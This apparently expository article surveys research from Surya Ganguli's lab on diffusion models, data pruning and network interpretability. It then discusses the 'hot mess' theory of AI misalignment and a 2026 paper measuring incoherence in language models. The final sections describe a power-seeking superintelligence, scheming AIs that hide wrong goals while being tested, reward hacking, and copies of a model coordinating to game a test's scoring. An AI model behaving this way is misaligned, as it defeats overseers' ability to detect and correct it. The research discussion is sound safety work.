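A diffusion model that reached its training goal perfectly would be useless, because it could only reproduce its training images. Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, asked what prevents this. For a finite set of training images x₁, x₂ and so on, the exact score is

s(x) = Σ Wᵢ · (a · xᵢ − x) / (1 − a²)

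where a is the factor by which the forward process has shrunk the images so far. Wᵢ is the probability that the noisy image x came from training image xᵢ. Each training image therefore pulls on x in proportion to Wᵢ. As x moves toward one of them, that image's Wᵢ grows, which strengthens the pull further, and x ends up as an exact copy.

Kamb and Ganguli studied convolutional networks, which process every part of an image with the same small filters. They made two assumptions about them:

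- **Locality:** the change to a pixel depends only on a small patch around it.
- **Equivariance:** shifting the input image shifts the output by the same amount, so the network does not know where in the image a patch lies.

They then worked out the best score that a network can produce under these limits. With equivariance alone, it can only generate shifted copies of training images. With locality alone, each pixel has its own set of probabilities, so different parts of the picture can come from different training images, but only from the same position. With both, the network generates a mosaic of patches that can come from anywhere in any training image. For example, a training set of one black and one white image yields a huge number of black-and-white patterns. If the patches are three pixels across, these are all the patterns in which each pixel has the majority color of its own patch.

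The theory requires one measurement from a trained network, the size of the patches, which shrinks as an image takes shape. It can then predict the particular image that the network will generate from the same starting noise. Kamb and Ganguli report a median r², the share of pixel variation that the theory explains, of 0.94 to 0.96 for the best network on each of four sets of small images. Their detailed results are lower for two of the sets, including 0.90 for CIFAR-10, but even these are a close match for a theory that involves no training.

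The theory also explains why image generators produce too many fingers or limbs. Late in the process the patches are less than about five pixels wide, so distant parts of an image can each become a trouser leg regardless of how many legs are already there. The theory and the trained networks both produced three-legged trousers from the same noise.

The theory is less accurate for networks with attention, which lets distant parts of an image influence one another. For one such network, its median r² fell to about 0.77, still above the 0.48 for the theory of perfect copying. The network often seemed to cut a recognizable object out of the predicted mosaic, which locality cannot explain. The assumption of equivariance can also fail. One network trained on faces had learned where eyes and mouths belong, and a theory with locality alone described it better. More capable image generators rely on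 attention, so the theory explains only part of what they do. Physicists have begun to extend it, and *Information Spreading in Diffusion Models from Effective Field Theory* (2026) starts from the local, equivariant model.

### The cost of scaling laws

The lab's work on data pruning starts from a different problem, the amount of data that models need. A scaling law describes how a model's error E falls as the number of training examples P grows:

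E = c · P^(−ν)

The constant c depends on the task, and the exponent ν sets how fast the error falls. Halving the error requires P to grow by a factor of 2^(1/ν), which is 1,024 times the data when ν = 0.1. *Beyond neural scaling laws* (Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues, 2022) cites a slightly worse measured exponent of 0.095 for a large language model. In machine translation the exponents run from 0.35 to 0.48, so four to seven times the data would be enough.

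Such slow progress suggests that most new examples repeat what a model has already learned. Paul, Ganguli and Gintare Karolina Dziugaite had tested this in a 2021 paper on training with a "data diet". They trained about ten networks briefly and ranked each image by the average size of the networks' errors on it. A new network trained on only the hardest half of CIFAR-10 was as accurate as one trained on all of it. On a similar dataset with 100 classes, a network needed the hardest 75% of the images to match the accuracy of training on all of them.

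### Which examples to keep

Sorscher and colleagues worked out when this should succeed. Sorscher and Robert Geirhos contributed equally while interning at Meta, and Ganguli and Meta's Ari Morcos were joint senior authors. As a simple case, they studied the perceptron, a single-layer network that sorts inputs into two classes. A "teacher" perceptron labels random inputs, and a "student" learns from them. Inputs are harder the closer they are to the teacher's dividing line.

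Which examples to keep depends on how many the student has for each of its weights. Easy examples are best when data are scarce, because they show roughly where the line is. With plentiful data, the student has already learned this and gains more from the hard examples. The group found the same switch in an image-recognition network trained on CIFAR-10. Earlier researchers had probably missed it because they started with large datasets.

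In this model, training on random data gives an error inversely proportional to the number of examples. Keeping a fixed share of hard examples helps at first, but the error then goes back to falling at the same rate as with random data. If the share shrinks as the original dataset grows, the error can fall exponentially with the number of examples kept. This saves training time, but someone still has to collect and rank the larger dataset.

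The ranking also has to be very accurate. In practice the student has only an estimate of the dividing line. If the estimate is off by 10 degrees, pruning a very large dataset to less than 24% of its original size brings no further gain. If it is off by 20 degrees, the limit is 46%.

In experiments on three image collections, deep networks also beat the usual power law over the range tested. The gains were modest on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Most existing ranking methods did poorly there, and the best gave about the same accuracy with 80% of the images as with all of them. The group's own method came close to the best one without using labels. It uses a pretrained network to group similar images, then treats those far from the center of their group as hard. Every method tended to remove too many images from some classes, so the group had to rebalance the classes.

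Pruning worked better when a model had been pretrained on other data. A network pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet did as well when fine-tuned on only 10% of CIFAR-10 as when fine-tuned on all of it.

### Pruning at larger scale

The promised exponential gains depend on discarding most of a dataset. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that methods that rank individual examples are generally unsuitable once 30% or less of the data remains, and so cannot beat the power law. This fits the 2022 theory's warning about imperfect rankings, but it also suggests that the methods available at the time could not achieve exponential gains.

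More moderate pruning has worked for language models. At Databricks, Paul worked with Zachary Ankner and others on a 2024 study that used a model with 125 million weights to measure how predictable each document was. The group used these measurements to choose training text for a model with 3 billion weights. The larger model matched one trained on unpruned text in up to 1.45 times fewer steps, a useful saving but far from exponential.

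Morcos left Meta and co-founded DatologyAI, which selects and prepares training data for other companies. It advertises better models for less computing power. Because it sells this service, independent tests would be stronger evidence than its own comparisons.

Sachin Goyal, Pratyush Maini and colleagues found in 2024 that, for models that match images with captions, the right amount of pruning also depends on the computing budget. With a small budget, keeping only the best data worked well. With a larger one, the model went through the same examples many times and learned less from each repeat, so it helped to add new data, even of lower quality. Sorscher and colleagues had expected pruning to help most with the largest datasets. Both findings can be true, because the filter can be stricter when there is more data to choose from but needs to be looser when the model trains for longer.

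## Interpretability and AI safety in the work of former members

Neuroscientists use recordings of neurons to try to work out how a brain performs a task. In 2019 Ganguli and several of his students applied the same kind of analysis to artificial networks, which are easier to study because researchers can see every weight and the activity of every unit. Two people from the lab, Aran Nayebi and Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, have since written about AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people want.

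### How a network judges a review

A recurrent network reads a text one word at a time. After each word it updates its hidden state, a list of numbers that holds whatever it has kept from the text so far:

h(t) = F(h(t−1), x(t))

Here h is the hidden state, x is the current word and F is the update that the network has learned.

In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019), Maheswaranathan, Williams, Matthew Golub, Ganguli and David Sussillo studied networks that judge whether a review is positive or negative. They trained four types of recurrent network on three collections of text: 500,000 Yelp reviews, 50,000 film reviews and 11,855 single sentences about films. The activity of individual units looked meaningless, so they analyzed the hidden state as a whole.

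They began by looking for fixed points, states that barely change when the network receives no further input. Starting from states that the network had visited while reading, a program adjusted h to minimize

q = (1/N) · ‖h − F(h, 0)‖²

where N is the number of units. A state with q close to zero is a fixed point. The group found about 500 of them for each type of network, and they lay roughly along a line. One end of the line corresponded to a positive verdict and the other to a negative one. Such a line is called a line attractor, because the network quickly settles onto it from nearby states and then stays where it is. Neuroscientists already knew the idea from a 1996 theory of how the brain keeps the eyes still.

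Close to a fixed point, a linear equation approximates the network well:

Δh(t) = A · Δh(t−1) + B · x(t)

Δh is the distance from the fixed point, and A and B are tables of slopes. The table A splits into independent modes, each of which shrinks by a factor λ with every word. A mode therefore fades over about τ = 1/|ln λ| words, or about 1,000 words when λ = 0.999. The same formula gives the depth scale in signal propagation.

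In one network trained on Yelp reviews, the slowest mode lasted about 1,000 words and the next two about 100. By the end of an average review of 175 words, the slowest mode still retains about 84% of the first word's effect, while a mode that lasts 100 words retains 17%.

The slowest mode also pointed along the line of fixed points. Words like "amazing" pushed the state toward the positive end, words like "horrible" toward the negative end, and neutral words hardly moved it. The network mostly kept a running tally of positive and negative words. The group found this mechanism in nearly every combination of network and text, although the simplest type of network also showed an unstable oscillation on Yelp reviews.

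A tally explains most of what these networks can do. On Yelp reviews, a model that ignores word order was right 93.4% of the time, against 95.8% for the best recurrent network. On the longer film reviews, the model that ignores word order beat all four recurrent networks. But a tally cannot handle phrases such as "not bad", and Maheswaranathan and colleagues suspected that the networks handled them with a further mechanism. The linear equation was off by only about 10% for a single word, but the errors built up over a whole review and made its predictions much less accurate.

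*How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) addressed this gap with an artificial task in which "extremely" strengthens the next word and "not" affects the next four. The trained network again had a line attractor, along with short-lived modes that carried the effects of those two words. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) uses the same approach and describes the general pattern for sorting text into N categories, in which the stable states fill a shape with N − 1 dimensions, so two categories give a line and three give a triangle.

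### Explaining a model of the retina

The lab's network models predicted how a salamander's retina responds to natural scenes almost as accurately as the randomness of the cells allows. But the lab might merely have replaced one system it did not understand with another. In *From deep learning to mechanistic understanding in neuroscience* (2019), Tanaka, Nayebi and colleagues tried to find out whether it had by reducing the models to the few parts that matter for a given response.

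The model's first layer has eight types of unit, each repeated at 36 × 36 positions, or 10,368 units in all. The method gives every unit a share of the output r:

A = z · ∫₀¹ (∂r/∂z) dα

Here z is the unit's activity and α is the strength of the stimulus, which rises from 0 to its full value, 1. The integral is the average slope of the output with respect to z as the stimulus rises. Suppose the output is z² and the unit's activity reaches 3. The slope rises from 0 to 6, so its average is 3, and the unit's share is 3 × 3 = 9, which is the whole output. A linear estimate based on the slope at the start, which is 0, would wrongly put the unit's share at 0.

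Many laboratory stimuli, such as flashes that fill the whole field of view, look the same at every position. For these stimuli, Tanaka and colleagues could add up the shares of all units of each type, which left eight numbers instead of 10,368. They built a smaller network from the types with the largest shares.

They applied this to a puzzling effect. If a light flashes steadily 6 to 12 times a second and then skips a flash, some retinal cells fire a large burst at about the time the flash was due. One earlier theory required certain cells to oscillate in step with the flashes, but recordings suggested that they do not. Another explained why the start of the burst shifts with the flash rate, but not why its peak does.

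The reduced network has three pathways. One responds to dimming and explains the small responses to ordinary flashes. The other two respond to brightening and produce the burst. The first of these peaks early and adds up several flashes, so it contributes more when they come quickly. The second peaks late and responds only to the last flash. The burst therefore peaks earlier when the flashes are fast.

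For three other effects, including cells firing sooner when contrast changes sharply, the method produced explanations broadly like those physiologists had already proposed. This is good evidence that it can find real mechanisms. The three-pathway explanation was new, and Tanaka and colleagues left it for future experiments to test.

### Interpretability and alignment

Both 2019 papers look for the computations inside a trained network, as mechanistic interpretability does today. Researchers who study language models also measure how much each part contributes to an output and look for small circuits that reproduce a behavior. This similarity in method does not show that their work descends from the lab's. Unlike large language models, the 2019 networks each did one narrow job. Researchers could also check the account of the retina against decades of physiology, but nobody has a comparable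 independent account of what happens inside a large language model.

Ganguli has made the connection to AI safety himself. Ganguli, in *Trends in ML/AI*, the slides for a 2023 talk, presented mechanistic interpretability as a subject that unites neuroscience, physics and AI. He asked how to align AI systems with human values and replied with more basic questions about how the systems work and what they understand. He also suggested that governments could use interpretability to audit AI systems, and that engineers could use it to edit them, for example to honor a person's right to be forgotten. His detailed examples came from the retina and from grid cells, so the talk is better evidence of his interest in alignment than of progress on it. On image generators, he mentioned artists' rights and deepfakes as concerns. (Deep Ganguli, who works at Anthropic, is a different person and not part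 of this group.)

Nayebi, a co-author of the retina paper, later turned to the theory of alignment. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) treats alignment as a problem of reaching agreement and applies complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much work a problem requires. It draws on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's 2005 analysis of the complexity of agreement, and Nayebi thanks Aaronson for early discussions.

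### The hot mess argument

Sohl-Dickstein's work on alignment is about how a very capable system would fail. In a common account of the danger, a superintelligent AI pursues a slightly wrong goal so effectively that it seizes power to achieve it. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) pointed out in an essay that this account assumes the AI will be extremely coherent, meaning nearly everything it does serves one fixed goal. People are highly intelligent, but they change their minds and undermine their own plans. He proposed that more intelligent agents tend to be less coherent or, in his phrase, more of a "hot mess".

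To test this, he recruited 14 scientists he knew, most with experience in both neuroscience and machine learning. Some of them drew up a list of 60 animals and other organisms, people, organizations and AI models. Five ranked the whole list by intelligence and six others ranked it by coherence, without knowing the hypothesis. Within each category, the entities ranked as more intelligent were generally ranked as less coherent.

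The survey collected opinions, and Sohl-Dickstein called it a pilot. The volunteers largely agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence, so they may have interpreted that question differently. He also noted that a clever plan can look incoherent to someone who does not understand it, and that a sufficiently intelligent system might deliberately make itself more coherent.

Another of his caveats weakens the argument more. He suggested that an agent's power to achieve a goal is roughly its total capability multiplied by the share of that capability it uses coherently. If capability rises from 10 to 100 while that share falls from 50% to 20%, effective power still rises from 5 to 20, so a less coherent AI could be more dangerous.

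Critics made much the same point. In response to a copy of the essay, *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, a commenter on LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss AI risk, argued that it works only if an agent has to be more coherent than its victims to harm them. This is false, since people destroy anthills without being more coherent than ants. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* likewise argued that a system's influence on its surroundings matters more than its coherence.

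Sohl-Dickstein wrote that AI could change the world in both "wonderful and terrible ways" and that alignment research was important. But he thought incoherent systems would cause harm more like industrial accidents, and that people would notice the problem early because it would be visible at every stage of development. He considered several other routes to catastrophe at least as plausible as a misaligned superintelligence, including a world war in which all sides use AI to target civilians with weapons of mass destruction, a government that uses an obedient AI to control everyone permanently, and an economy that no longer needs human workers.

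### Measuring incoherence

Three years later, he and four co-authors replaced opinions with measurements. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, did the research through a fellowship program at Anthropic, and thanked Andrew Saxe for discussions. They gave a model the same task many times and split its average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how much the answers differ from one another. Incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

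incoherence = variance / error

Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that answers 12 every time has a squared bias of 4, no variance and an incoherence of 0. A model that alternates between 8 and 12 has no bias, a variance of 4 and an incoherence of 1. Both have the same total error, but only the first makes a consistent mistake.

The models included Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family. They answered general-knowledge and difficult science questions, fixed software bugs, and responded to questions meant to reveal unsafe attitudes, such as a wish to survive. On every kind of task, incoherence rose as the models reasoned longer or took more actions.

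Harder questions usually need more reasoning, which could explain this result, so the group also compared different attempts at the same question. Attempts with more reasoning than usual were still more incoherent, although about equally accurate. This rules out differences in difficulty between questions as the explanation, but not every alternative. For instance, a long argument may be able to support more of the possible answers than a short one, which would be a property of the question rather than the model.

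Telling a model to reason for longer, by contrast, made answers more accurate and, for every model but Sonnet 4, slightly less incoherent. Averaging several answers reduced incoherence much more, because the average of E independent answers has the same bias but only 1/E of the variance. If bias and variance start out contributing equally, averaging 32 answers cuts incoherence from 50% to about 3%. However, an AI agent cannot go back and average several attempts after it has deleted a file or sent a message.

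Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent than smaller ones on easy questions but more incoherent on the hardest ones. The group also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these networks grew, their ability to aim for the right point (lower bias) improved much faster than their ability to reach it reliably (lower variance).

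Hägele and colleagues took this as evidence that future failures may resemble industrial accidents. Their example is an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry. They made an exception for badly chosen training goals, because a model that learns to do exactly what the wrong reward encourages will make consistent errors. They therefore recommended more work on such goals and on reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted. *The Hot Mess of AI* did not test badly chosen goals, because its tasks had clear right answers.

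### Criticism and replies

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the LessWrong writer RobertM objected to the study. His main complaint was that the technical meaning of "incoherence" differs from the ordinary one. A model that almost never fails counts as highly incoherent if its few errors are random, yet it could be very good at pursuing a goal. He also thought the abstract overemphasized the cases in which larger models were more incoherent. For Google's Gemma 3 models, incoherence fell with size on four of five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest. He also argued that the small networks in the imitation experiment had a large bias because they lacked ability, which is not the same as having a wrong goal.

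Sohl-Dickstein apologized for the blog post that accompanied the study, saying the group had written it too hastily, and they revised it. The paper now uses the narrower term "error-incoherence". But he defended the research, arguing that companies train their models to make fewer errors and that the study examines what the remaining errors will look like. If they are mostly variance, copies of a model are unlikely to all pursue the same wrong goal, or to pursue one for long. He also expects measured trends to predict the behavior of superintelligent systems better than thought experiments do.

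They disagreed most sharply about scheming, in which an AI hides a wrong goal until it can act on it. Sohl-Dickstein replied that a schemer's failures would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome people do not want. RobertM, answering a different commenter, wrote that schemers would look incoherent but friendly while researchers were measuring them. RobertM is right, because the measurement covers only the errors a model makes during a test, and a successful schemer would save its harmful behavior for later.

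In the same discussion, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the commenter RobertM was answering defended the study more narrowly. The commenter argued that a system that competently pursues the wrong goal should fail consistently, so random failures are some evidence against this kind of misalignment. They considered the evidence extremely weak but welcomed an attempt to test the question at all. That seems fair, since the finding about longer reasoning holds across quite different tasks, but extending it to superintelligent systems requires assumptions that the experiments did not test.

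The experiments also compared separate runs of a model, so they could not show how agents behave when they can communicate. If hundreds of copies of a model exchanged messages during a test and agreed to find out how the test was scored, their failures would be coordinated, not random. Hägele and colleagues' advice to work on reward hacking would cover such a case, but their comparison with industrial accidents would not.
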